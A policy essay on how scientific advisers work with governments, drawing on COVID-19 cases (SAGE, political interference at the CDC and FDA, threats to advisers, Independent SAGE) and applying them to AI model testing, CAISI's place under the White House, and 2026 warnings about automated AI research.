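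Politics still affected SAGE's work despite this distance. John Edmunds, one of its modellers, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether they were politically acceptable. The modellers were guessing what ministers would consider, and an early conversation could have corrected them. Few of them learned what happened to their advice. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said it "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

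Freedman, writing in August 2020, is right about the early weeks, but the autumn that followed is a harder test of his argument. Johnson heard from scientists with competing views in September and still chose measures that Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, judged unlikely to work. Engaging with scientists helps a minister understand the options, but it cannot make an unwelcome option acceptable.

A sensible compromise is to involve ministers before and after the scientists reach their conclusions, but not during. At the start, ministers should state their aims and the options they would consider, and advisers should be free to add others. Afterwards, ministers question the scientists, and the government publishes the scientists' written conclusions so that outsiders can spot any that politicians have changed. Officials can attend the scientific meetings as observers. Under SAGE's rules, observers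 may ask questions but do not join the debate.

### The missing economic advice

The UK had no economic equivalent of SAGE. Officials discussed creating one in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise. In September a briefing paper recommended that Sunak "push back strongly" against a circuit breaker and called its economic effects "catastrophic". According to Hallett, the paper did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker. In October Johnson was still writing, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

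Lombardelli told the Inquiry that there were too many unknowns, including how people would behave, for a reliable model. That was a real difficulty, but SAGE faced many of the same unknowns and used scenarios to deal with them.

The gap weakened SAGE's position in two ways. First, SAGE gave estimates for infections and deaths, while the cost of a lockdown was described only as "catastrophic", so ministers could assume any figure they liked. Second, SAGE looked like a lobby for health, because nobody else was explaining that an uncontrolled epidemic would also hurt businesses. Ministers could easily compare a lockdown with a normal autumn, even though a normal autumn was no longer possible.

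To decide when to lock down, ministers needed both probabilities, which modellers could estimate, and costs, which economists could estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week lockdown now costs £10 billion and a four-week lockdown later costs £20 billion. If ministers wait, there is a 90% chance that they will need the longer lockdown, so waiting has an expected cost of £18 billion. If acting now cuts that chance to 30%, it has an expected cost of £10 billion plus 30% of £20 billion, or £16 billion, so it is cheaper even without counting deaths. But if acting now cuts the chance only to 50%, its expected cost is £20 billion and waiting is cheaper.

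Schooling, loneliness and other illnesses mattered as well. From April 2020 the Scottish government considered four kinds of harm together: direct harm from COVID-19, other health harms, harm to society and harm to the economy. This was better than having a separate paper from each department, although Hallett found little substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations. She recommends that governments routinely publish economic and social advice alongside the science.

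Sasse and colleagues argue that the Cabinet Office should combine the different kinds of advice, because an outside committee cannot make the Treasury and the health department work together. Adding a few economists to SAGE would therefore not have been enough.

### What to bring to a minister with an AI risk finding

An AI adviser who brings only a risk finding will be in SAGE's position. In the invented example, a model attacked a simulated electricity network ten days before its planned release. A minister who hears about the test will soon hear from the business department how much a delay would cost. The adviser should bring a page like the following to the same meeting.

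| Option | Effect on the danger | Main costs | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Weakly defended companies stay exposed | Repairs and lost output if an attack succeeds | Nobody |
| Warn electricity companies | Some will fix their defences within ten days | Engineers' time; other maintenance waits | Energy department and the companies |
| Give only vetted security firms access for a month | Fewer people could misuse the model, if the vetting works | Other customers wait; the developer loses sales | Developer |
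| Delay the release by three months | Most time for repairs, unless a rival releases a similar model first | Larger loss of sales; defenders wait too | Developer |

The row for doing nothing is essential because the Treasury's September paper lacked one. Each row also needs a rough cost, with a range and a level of confidence. The people who tested the model should leave these estimates to economists and the energy department, who know more about the costs. A tester who guesses badly may also discredit the test result.

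The page should also say when each option expires. A warning to electricity companies becomes less useful each day, and by the tenth day it is too late to limit access before the release.

Before the meeting, the adviser should show the page to the officials who would carry out each option. If the energy department thinks the companies cannot repair anything in ten days, the minister needs to hear that while there is still time to choose something else.

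## Protecting advisers from political interference and threats

Officials who see an adviser's findings before the minister does can correct a mistaken cost figure, but they can also press the adviser to soften a result they dislike. Political appointees in the United States repeatedly applied such pressure in 2020, and in 2025 the health secretary replaced an entire committee of vaccine advisers. Members of the public have also sent death threats to advisers in several countries.

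### Direction and interference

A government is entitled to reject the advice it receives. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK government lifted most of England's restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk. That October, ministers in Northern Ireland ordered four weeks of "circuit breaker" restrictions, although their advisers had recommended six. Both decisions may have been mistakes, but they were legitimate political direction because the ministers did not alter the scientists' advice.

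Political interference changes a finding or who hears it. A politician might rewrite a conclusion, hold back a report or tell an agency what to conclude. Everyone who later relies on the finding, including voters, then has a false picture of the evidence.

A useful test for political interference is whether a politician who changes or delays a scientific report would have let one with the opposite findings go out unaltered and on time. By this test, a rule that every report goes to the press office two days before publication is not interference, but a two-day delay only for the report that embarrasses the president is. The test is hard to apply because it depends on motives, which outsiders can seldom establish without the relevant emails.

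Official guidance is harder to judge because it mixes science with policy. If tests for a disease are scarce, ministers may decide who gets them, but they should not present that decision as the scientists' view of who needs one. Dismissals are also hard to judge because governments can change their advisers. But dismissing one over a finding, as David Nutt's supporters believed the Home Secretary had done in 2009, puts pressure on the others to avoid unwelcome findings.

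### The CDC's reports and testing guidance

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes new findings in its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which doctors and local health officials use to decide what to do. On 8 August 2020 Paul Alexander, a science adviser in the health department's press office, emailed the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, accusing the agency of writing "hit pieces on the administration". He wanted the CDC to stop all the reports until he could read and "tweak" them.

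In an investigation by the Democratic-controlled House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, Charlotte Kent, the editor of the weekly report, testified that her superiors told her to delete Alexander's email, and that she understood that the instruction came from Redfield. Redfield said he had told staff to ignore Alexander's comments. Kent also described a delay to a report on a summer camp in Georgia, where 260 of the 344 campers and staff with test results had caught the virus. The report came out on 31 July, the day Redfield testified to Congress, instead of earlier that week. The delay mattered because schools were then deciding whether to reopen.

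In its October 2022 report on the CDC, *It Was Compromised*, the subcommittee counted 19 CDC publications that political appointees had tried to alter, rebut or delay, succeeding at least five times. The emails and sworn interviews behind the report are much stronger evidence than its general conclusions, because Democratic staff wrote it and chose what to quote.

On 24 August 2020 the CDC changed its testing advice to say that people without symptoms did "not necessarily need a test", even after close contact with an infected person. Scientists already knew that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The subcommittee found that Scott Atlas, a radiologist advising the White House, had pushed for less testing of people without symptoms. Brett Giroir, who ran the administration's testing programme, said the new wording was a joint effort and that the CDC's director had approved it.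 The CDC reversed the change on 18 September.

The administration could have defended a policy of saving tests for nursing homes. But readers of the CDC's website would have taken the new wording to mean that the agency's scientists thought exposed people could safely go without a test. That made the change interference, even though Redfield had agreed to it.

### Drugs and vaccines at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise an unapproved product in an emergency if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This standard is low enough that an agency under pressure can meet it with weak evidence.

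On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, a week after President Trump had promoted it as a possible "game changer". The evidence for the drug came mostly from laboratory work and small studies. Rick Bright, who led the federal agency that develops emergency medicines, said in a whistleblower complaint that officials had pressed him to make the drug widely available, then removed him from his post for resisting. The health department disputed this and later settled with him.

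In June a large British trial, RECOVERY, found that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In its final results, 27% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who did not. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, kept pressing the agency to restore it. The agency refused, though Stephen Hahn, then its commissioner, told the subcommittee that he had felt this pressure. Navarro was free to argue that the FDA had misread the evidence, but ordering the agency to reach a different conclusion would have been interference.

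On 22 August 2020, President Trump accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying treatments until after the election. The next day, the FDA authorised convalescent plasma, blood plasma from people who have recovered from COVID-19. At a press conference with Trump, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said that if the data held up, plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. The Republican convention began on 24 August.

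Hahn had misread the figure. In the Mayo Clinic study behind it, 8.9% of patients whose plasma contained the most antibodies died within a week, compared with 13.7% of those whose plasma contained the least. That is a relative reduction of 35%, but only about five fewer deaths per 100 patients. The study also had no comparison group without plasma, so it could not show whether plasma reduced deaths. Hahn admitted the error the next day and denied that politics had affected the decision. The RECOVERY trial later found that 24% of patients died whether or not they received plasma. The FDA may well have met its legal standard, but its commissioner had exaggerated the benefit at a political event.

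The FDA did better with vaccines. In September it drafted guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the final dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. That wait made authorisation before the election on 3 November very unlikely, and the White House held up the guidance. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard in a briefing document for its outside vaccine advisers' meeting later that month. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

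Once the standard was public, the outside advisers could judge every vaccine against it, and anyone who wanted to lower it would have had to do so openly. Pfizer applied on 20 November, when it had enough follow-up data, and the FDA authorised its vaccine on 11 December. The standard probably also held because the companies had reputations to protect and the FDA had already told them what it expected.

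How long to follow trial participants was partly a value judgement, because people were dying of COVID-19 while the trials continued. The president could legitimately have argued for one month instead of two and accepted responsibility for the extra risk. Delaying the guidance let the White House avoid making that argument.

### Why nobody reported it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the CDC, the FDA and two other health agencies in its *Scientific Integrity* report of April 2022. None of the four had procedures that defined political interference or described how staff should report it, and none could identify a formal internal complaint of such interference between 2010 and 2021.

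Employees nevertheless told the GAO that they had seen what they considered interference. They had not reported it because they feared retaliation, did not know how to report it or assumed that their leaders already knew. The GAO heard only from employees who chose to speak, so it could not estimate how common interference was. But its findings show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agency is free of political pressure. The health department accepted the GAO's recommendations to write procedures and train staff.

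### The removal of the vaccine advisers

The CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should receive which vaccines. Its votes also decide which vaccines most private health plans must cover at no cost. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members, saying that this would restore public confidence. He then appointed new members.

The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her job on 27 August, less than a month after the Senate had confirmed her. She testified that she had refused Kennedy's demands to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance and to dismiss senior scientists without cause. Kennedy disputed her account. If her account is accurate, the demand for advance approval was clear interference, because nobody can honestly approve a scientific recommendation before seeing the evidence for it.

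Kennedy's defenders point out that other administrations have also replaced whole committees. *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone, 2026) cites the Environmental Protection Agency, which removed the members of two scientific committees in 2021 under President Biden. Some of the removed advisers sued, and a federal court rejected their claims. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees, but the precedent is real and shows that replacing a committee is not necessarily interference. It also matters whether the new members are qualified and free to reach their own conclusions.

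On 16 March 2026, a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled that Kennedy had ignored a US law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), Murphy blocked 13 appointees, set aside the new committee's votes and stopped the CDC from cutting the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained his legal authority for the block.

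The committee has not met since Murphy's ruling. In *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter article critical of the legal block, Jaxen (2026) reports that the CDC has cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for February 2027. The agency is seeking nominations for new members and has a new director, Erica Schwartz.

The court protected the public from unqualified advice, but left the country without a working committee to assess new vaccines. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but private insurers do not have to cover it without a committee vote, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026). Some patients have already paid for it themselves.

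### Threats from the public

Researchers began to measure abuse of scientists and health officials during the pandemic. Their surveys cover different groups, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Who took part | What they reported | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2021 | 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 | 15% had received death threats; 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence | Not a random sample; victims may have been keener to answer |
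| *Science*, 2022 | 510 researchers who had published on COVID-19 | 38% had suffered some form of attack, from insults to death threats | Only about 1 in 20 of those contacted replied |
| CDC, 2021 | About 26,000 US public health workers | 12% had received threats because of their work | Volunteers, surveyed at a stressful time |
| Julie Ward and colleagues, 2022 | US local health departments | 57% had been targets of harassment by January 2021 | Counts departments, not people |

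The scientists in *Nature*'s survey had all appeared in the media, which probably helps explain why so many had received serious threats. An adviser who speaks at televised briefings is likely to receive more abuse than a colleague who only writes papers for the committee.

Some threats came close to violence, or led to it. In May 2021 a Belgian soldier, Jürgen Conings, took rocket launchers and other weapons from his barracks and waited near the home of Marc Van Ranst, a virologist who advised the government. Van Ranst and his family spent about a month in hiding, until searchers found Conings's body. Conings was already on a terrorism watch list, but the army had left him with access to weapons. In June 2021 two men grabbed and jostled Chris Whitty in a London park while filming him, and both were later convicted. In August 2025 a man who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health fired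 hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta, killing a police officer.

Anthony Fauci needed bodyguards from early in the pandemic. In 2022 a court sentenced a man to just over three years in prison for emailing threats to kill Fauci and his family. Fauci kept his government protection after he retired, until Trump ended it in January 2025 and said Fauci could hire his own guards. Trump had criticised Fauci for years, and serving advisers could see from the decision that their own safety might one day depend on a politician they had displeased.

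There is fairly good evidence that abuse makes experts withdraw. Ward and colleagues counted 222 US public health officials who left their posts between March 2020 and January 2021, about 80 of whom had experienced harassment. Some of the 80 might have left anyway, since the work was exhausting. In *Nature*'s survey, the scientists attacked most often were the most likely to say that abuse had greatly reduced their willingness to give interviews. Surveys like this may understate the effect because they miss people who have already stopped speaking publicly.

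Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer during the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. He worried that such abuse would discourage others from taking similar roles. A government may never know which experts declined to advise it for this reason.

### The White House and CAISSI

CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, has received ordinary political direction. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a new mission that stressed national security and American competitiveness. He announced the change publicly, which allowed Oduro (2025) to object, in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, that it moved the institute away from working with academics and civil society.

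The changes in 2026 were less open. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The halt was meant to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on model testing. The centre continued to test models for the government.

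On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. An earlier CNA report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described the administration's plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

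Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and more money. They have a point, because the centre had little influence where it was. Transformer reports that it was only marginally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models, and that neither the government nor the companies are legally required to listen to it. Britain's AISI has close links to its government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, yet AISI's warning to the prime minister still became public.

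The larger problem is that the centre had already stopped publishing when it moved closer to the White House. If an official now softened a finding, nobody outside the government could compare the new version with the original. An informal reporting line may also leave no record of who asked for the change.

The halt itself is not clearly interference. It applied to every model assessment, and the administration had a plausible security reason, because a detailed report can help attackers. But that reason was temporary. The White House finalised its framework for testing models in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released it. The centre was still not publishing assessments in November.

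The centre's next publications will be good evidence of whether the halt has become interference. In 2025 it released a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If it now publishes critical findings about Chinese models but withholds equally critical ones about American models, that will be interference. So far there is no public evidence that anyone has altered its findings.

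### Which safeguards work

**Integrity rules** are most useful when they define interference and specify who investigates it. The health department adopted a stronger policy in 2024, after the GAO's report. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to drop the changes they had made to such policies under Biden, and to put a political appointee in charge of investigating violations. An employee who believes a political appointee has changed a finding is unlikely to report it to another appointee. Legislators should therefore put the main rules in law and let staff take complaints to a body outside the government's control, such as a parliamentary auditor.

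Advisers can also protect themselves. If an official wants a finding changed, the adviser should ask for the request and the reason in writing, and keep the original version of the finding. An official with a good scientific point will usually be willing to write it down.

The vaccine committee's members had fixed terms, but Kennedy removed them anyway. Fixed terms do little to protect advisers unless the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. For committees, the law could also keep members in place until qualified successors take over, which would prevent sudden purges and long vacancies. Ministers need to be able to remove incompetent or dishonest advisers, but they should have to give the legislature their reasons.

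Leaving a post empty can also weaken an agency. On 17 November 2026 the White House withdrew its nominee to lead the FDA. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is presiding over a public health disaster* (2026), an opinion column, cites a warning from Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, that a series of acting commissioners may have less independence than a confirmed one. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to please whoever makes the appointment. Monarez's dismissal shows that confirmation offers little protection, although it did give senators a reason to question her and Kennedy in public.

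**Publication by default** was the most effective safeguard in the American cases. The FDA kept its vaccine standard after publishing it, whereas the CDC's scientists lost control of their testing guidance in private. But unless a law requires publication, an executive can stop it with a phone call. Where security rules out immediate publication, an AI testing centre could send a dated copy of each finding to a congressional committee or the GAO before the White House sees it. Officials could still disagree with the finding, but they could not secretly rewrite it. Five Democratic senators suggested a similar division in August when they asked the administration for a public explanation of how it restricts AI models, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

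Outside testers offer another check. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so they would not depend on the companies they assess. Such a body would also make it harder for a government to hide a result, provided the president could not cut its funding at will.

**Security and legal support.** Most outside advisers are academics who don't have their own security staff or lawyers. The government should arrange a police risk assessment before it publishes their names, and give them a contact they can call at any hour. Dutch universities have run a national hotline for threatened scientists since 2022. In 2021, Colorado made it a crime to publish public health workers' personal details in order to endanger them. The government should also pay advisers' legal costs if someone sues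 them over honest advice.

The police, rather than ministers, should decide how long an adviser's protection lasts, because threats can continue after the adviser leaves the job or loses the government's favour. A scientist with a family will reasonably want to know the arrangements before agreeing to serve. For AI advisers, the terms should also cover pressure from companies, for example by promising testers legal help if a developer sues them over their findings.

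## Responding to critics and rival expert groups

Official advisers need protection from threats, but they should expect criticism from other scientists. In an emergency, some critics form a counter-advisory body, a self-appointed group of experts that gives public advice in competition with the official advisers. Britain's best-known example is Independent SAGE, which began work in May 2020. In 2026, researchers, many of them employed by AI companies, made two public interventions that official advisers on AI also have to answer.

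### What rival groups can do

Official advisers mostly answer the questions that ministers ask. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (Michie, Ball and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from July 2021, when England was about to lift its remaining restrictions. SAGE's modellers estimated what would happen afterwards, but not what would happen if the restrictions stayed, apparently because nobody had asked them to. Two of the article's four authors belonged to Independent SAGE and so had an interest in the argument, but the modelling did have this gap.

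A rival group can study an option missing from the official advice, criticise ministers by name, and work openly with the teachers or doctors who have to carry out a policy. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* that governments expect advisers to be both neutral and useful, although useful advice requires judgements about aims. A rival group can give up neutrality, but it rarely sees unpublished data, and ministers seldom ask it questions.

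### The founding of Independent SAGE

David King, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) from 2000 to 2007, set up Independent SAGE while the membership of the official committee was still secret. He complained in Prospect that since 2010 the prime minister's office had vetted every media request to chief scientific advisers, and that they were no longer free to explain their advice in public. As GCSA, he had persuaded two prime ministers to let him explain his advice publicly on everything except security.

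The group streamed its first official meeting live on 4 May 2020. King wanted viewers to see scientists debating and reviewing one another's work, according to Wonkhe's *SAGE shows that public trust in science is as live a question as ever*. The government published the names of SAGE's members the same day. Clarke reports in *Covid-19's rebel scientists*, a BMJ feature of October 2021, that the group's chair, the virologist Deenan Pillay, did not claim credit for the timing.

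Independent SAGE had 12 members, from fields including mathematics, public health, virology and behavioural science. Susan Michie, a psychologist, took part in both Independent SAGE and the official SAGE, and six of the seven people in Independent SAGE's behavioural group also sat on SAGE's.

The government stopped its daily press conferences on 23 June 2020, and Independent SAGE began weekly briefings three days later. One of its mathematicians usually presented the latest data, and then members took questions from journalists and the public.

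### From transparency to zero COVID

King had said the group would offer "robust, unbiased advice", but it soon took positions on policy.

| Date | Independent SAGE's position | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Delay the reopening of schools for two weeks, to mid-June | Began reopening some year groups on 1 June |
| June 2020 | Let local public health teams lead contact tracing | Kept a national, outsourced service |
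| From June 2020 | Pursue "zero COVID", by suppressing the virus and eventually eliminating it | Never adopted this aim for the UK |
| July 2020 | Make face coverings compulsory | Required them in English shops from 24 July |
| October 2020 | Introduce a package of restrictions early | Introduced regional tiers, then a lockdown |
| Early 2021 | Support a longer gap between vaccine doses | Had already chosen this |
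| July 2021 | Keep the remaining restrictions | Lifted them on 19 July |

Its members were now issue advocates, which is a legitimate role if they are open about it. But they also became less willing to show disagreement. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health, thought the evidence for compulsory masks and mass testing was too weak, and asked to add a note of dissent to the group's reports. Others objected, and in an email that Clarke saw, Pillay wrote that minority reports would "significantly reduce our impact". The group did not renew Pollock's membership in September 2020. It declined to comment on her departure, but told the BMJ that some people exploit uncertainty to delay action.

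A campaign is usually more effective when everyone gives the same message. But the official SAGE was supposed to report dissent, so Independent SAGE was asking the government for more openness about dissent than it practised itself.

The Citizens, an activist organisation founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, also raised about £40,000 for the group and offered it media support, but said it had no say in the scientists' conclusions. In 2021 The Citizens uploaded a promotional video with doctored footage of Boris Johnson, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, then removed it after complaints. A group that calls itself independent should explain such a connection prominently from the start.

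### The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

In October 2020 two groups of scientists published opposing statements on how to live with the virus until a vaccine arrived. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard wrote the Great Barrington Declaration at a libertarian think tank in Massachusetts. They proposed "focused protection", which meant shielding older and vulnerable people while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity through infection. They argued that lockdowns were doing lasting damage, especially to the young and the poor.

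The John Snow Memorandum, which The Lancet published ten days later, called this approach a dangerous fallacy. Its signatories doubted that immunity from infection would last and thought it impossible to isolate so many vulnerable people. They wanted governments to suppress the virus until vaccines and better treatments arrived.

Much of this dispute was factual and depended on how many infections shielding could prevent. The UK has roughly 12 million people aged 65 or over. If, for illustration, 60% of them caught the virus without shielding and 4% of those infected died, there would be 288,000 deaths. Preventing three-quarters of those infections would still leave 72,000 deaths, and preventing nine-tenths would leave about 29,000. Neither statement estimated how many infections shielding could prevent, although the Declaration's case depended on it.

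The John Snow Memorandum was right to put so much weight on vaccines, which soon arrived. The Great Barrington Declaration was right that closing schools did serious harm. But neither statement addressed how much harm to children is acceptable to prevent a given number of deaths, which is a question of values. The Memorandum's title joined "scientific consensus" to a call for action, as if the consensus settled what to do.

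Both groups collected thousands of signatures. The Declaration's early signatories included an apparently fake "Dr Johnny Bananas", which is a good reason not to judge an argument by how many signatures it has.

A third group, made up of former members of President Obama's PCAST, took a quieter approach. In 2020 the group, which included Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, published short reports on practical problems such as the national stockpile of medical supplies. They identified themselves as former members, so readers were unlikely to mistake their advice for the government's. There is little public evidence that the Trump administration used the advice, but one member of the group, Eric Lander, became President Biden's science adviser in 2021.

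### King's case and Pielke's reply

King thought rival groups were necessary because the official system had become secretive and controlled. He wrote that a stronger, transparent SAGE would have saved tens of thousands of lives. Earlier scrutiny might well have exposed SAGE's mistaken assumptions, but saving that many lives would also have required ministers to act on the better advice, and that autumn they rejected advice that was clear.

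In *Shadow Science Advice*, Pielke accepts that rival expert groups are a normal part of democracy. He calls their work "shadow science advice" after Britain's shadow cabinet, the opposition politicians who challenge the government while accepting its right to govern. But he worries that some rival groups weaken trust in institutions that everyone needs. He cites Scott Atlas, who attacked US health agencies in the media before President Trump brought him into the White House. He also cites polls showing that trust in the CDC and Anthony Fauci fell in 2020. But the president was attacking both, and political appointees were interfering with the CDC's work, so the polls cannot show how much of the fall rival experts caused.

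Pielke criticises Independent SAGE for its name and its slogan. The name caused confusion, and in May 2020 Labour's deputy leader, Angela Rayner, attributed one of the group's reports to SAGE. The slogan, "following the science", made the group's policy preferences look like scientific findings. Both criticisms are fair, and the group could have dealt with them by changing the name and slogan.

He prefers the Dutch Red Team, a voluntary group that described its disagreements with the government as disagreements over policy. In 2021 it withdrew from public debate because its members thought that repeating rejected advice would add to unrest. Their decision was considerate, but withdrawing is a poor general rule, because a government could then silence its critics by ignoring them, and advice that ministers reject one month may be right the next.

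Birch calls advice politically independent if politicians did not influence it, and politically neutral if it avoids contested value judgements. Independent SAGE was independent of ministers, but it wasn't neutral. The official SAGE was not fully independent, since Birch found records from autumn 2020 suggesting that the Cabinet Office had pressured it to assume that the government would control the epidemic well.

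### Did Independent SAGE make a difference?

The evidence that Independent SAGE directly affected UK policy is weak. The government never publicly considered zero COVID, and the group's members later judged their influence on ministers in London to be indirect at best. Its ideas had more influence in Scotland and among opposition politicians. Christina Pagel, one of its mathematicians, told Clarke that the people who took up its recommendations tended to be "the ones without that much power".

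Indirect influence is more plausible. James Wilsdon, who studies science policy, suggested that the group's strong arguments for lockdowns may have shifted the debate in that direction. Pollock, despite her later criticism, credited the group with doing a lot to get SAGE's membership and papers published. But journalists, MPs and other scientists were also pressing for publication, and nobody has separated the group's effect from theirs.

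Its effect on media coverage is much clearer. By October 2021 it had more than 85,000 media citations. Between 1,200 and 1,500 people watched a typical briefing live on YouTube, and another 10,000 to 20,000 watched later. Pagel thought the attention was partly due to government advisers' reluctance to speak to the press. However, citations measure how much attention the group received, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

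The evidence on trust is mixed. Some viewers found the briefings more trustworthy than official sources, but people who distrusted the government were probably more likely to watch. Michie and colleagues cite surveys in which public trust in scientists stayed high through the pandemic, so any damage to that trust from public disagreement was probably small. However, an internal paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records concern that media commentary by some SAGE participants had damaged policymakers' trust in the committee. It also notes that greater transparency had eased the pressure.

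### Two interventions on AI

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that research. The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

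Reporters sometimes exaggerated the request, as in Gold's CNN story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* points out, they did not ask for a pause. Some signatories went further in personal comments, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that survival required coordinating to slow down.

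The letter gives no data, so it is mainly useful as evidence of what informed people believe. Employees who warn about their own industry deserve attention, but OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, so signing it was probably not very risky for their staff.

The second intervention, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), contains much more evidence. It examines whether AI that improves AI could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, as well as Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

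Their argument depends on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI supplies more automated researchers, but new ideas also become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, progress would become ten times faster in about 18 months.

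Those are large conditions, and the authors discuss them candidly. Progress could stall if experiments need more computing power as models grow, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Training a model can also take three months or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that researchers have no agreed measure of how much AI research is already automated.

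Some authors also have financial interests. Pachocki works for OpenAI, Clark for Anthropic and Eric Horvitz for Microsoft, and Anton Korinek is affiliated with Anthropic and the University of Virginia. The paper lists Dawn Song only at the University of California, Berkeley, but the July letter describes her as a vice president at Meta. She may have changed jobs between the two documents, but readers still need to know about a recent job.

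These interests could influence the argument in either direction. A company may benefit if investors think its models are about to transform research, or if new rules burden smaller rivals more. But the authors propose mandatory reporting and independent auditors inside the companies, which would be costly for their employers. The authors also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one. The conflicts justify checking the claims but not dismissing them.

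Independent SAGE usually had less information than the official advisers. In AI, some of the critics work at the companies that hold the missing data. An official adviser could start by asking Pachocki and Clark which measurements in their paper their companies will release.

### How official advisers should respond

AI advisers should publish the data and assumptions behind their view of automated research, except anything hazardous, before they reply to Chan and colleagues. Critics who have to guess at the official reasoning will often guess wrong, and they can also complain about the secrecy.

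**Advisers should answer the strongest criticism in writing.** In October 2020 Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, emailed Fauci to call the scientists behind the Declaration "fringe epidemiologists" and ask for a "devastating published take down". When the email became public, it made a scientific disagreement look like a campaign against three people. It also gave one of them, Bhattacharya, a grievance, and in 2025 he became director of the same agency. Whitty responded better in November 2020, when he told MPs that the plan was scientifically weak, impractical and ethically difficult. This at least gave people three separate objections to debate.

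In a written answer, advisers should first state the criticism in words the critics would accept, then say which parts are right. They don't have time to answer everyone in an emergency, so they should answer the criticism that would most change the advice if it were true, even if another has more signatures.

**Critics should be invited to test the assumptions.** SAGE made a start in spring 2020 by giving one of its own members, Ian Boyd, the job of independent challenge, according to the newsletter publicstatistic. He also provided pastoral support to the committee, and it is hard to both comfort colleagues and attack their work. Outside critics would be better placed to challenge the committee. They should receive the same data as the official team, name the assumption they doubt and predict what will happen if they are right. Those with a financial interest can take part too, if someone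 else judges the results.

**Separate disagreements about science from disagreements about values.** The claims in the two AI interventions could be sorted like this.

| Claim | Kind of disagreement | What the official adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do most AI research within a few years | Forecast | Publish a probability and a date, and ask the authors for theirs |
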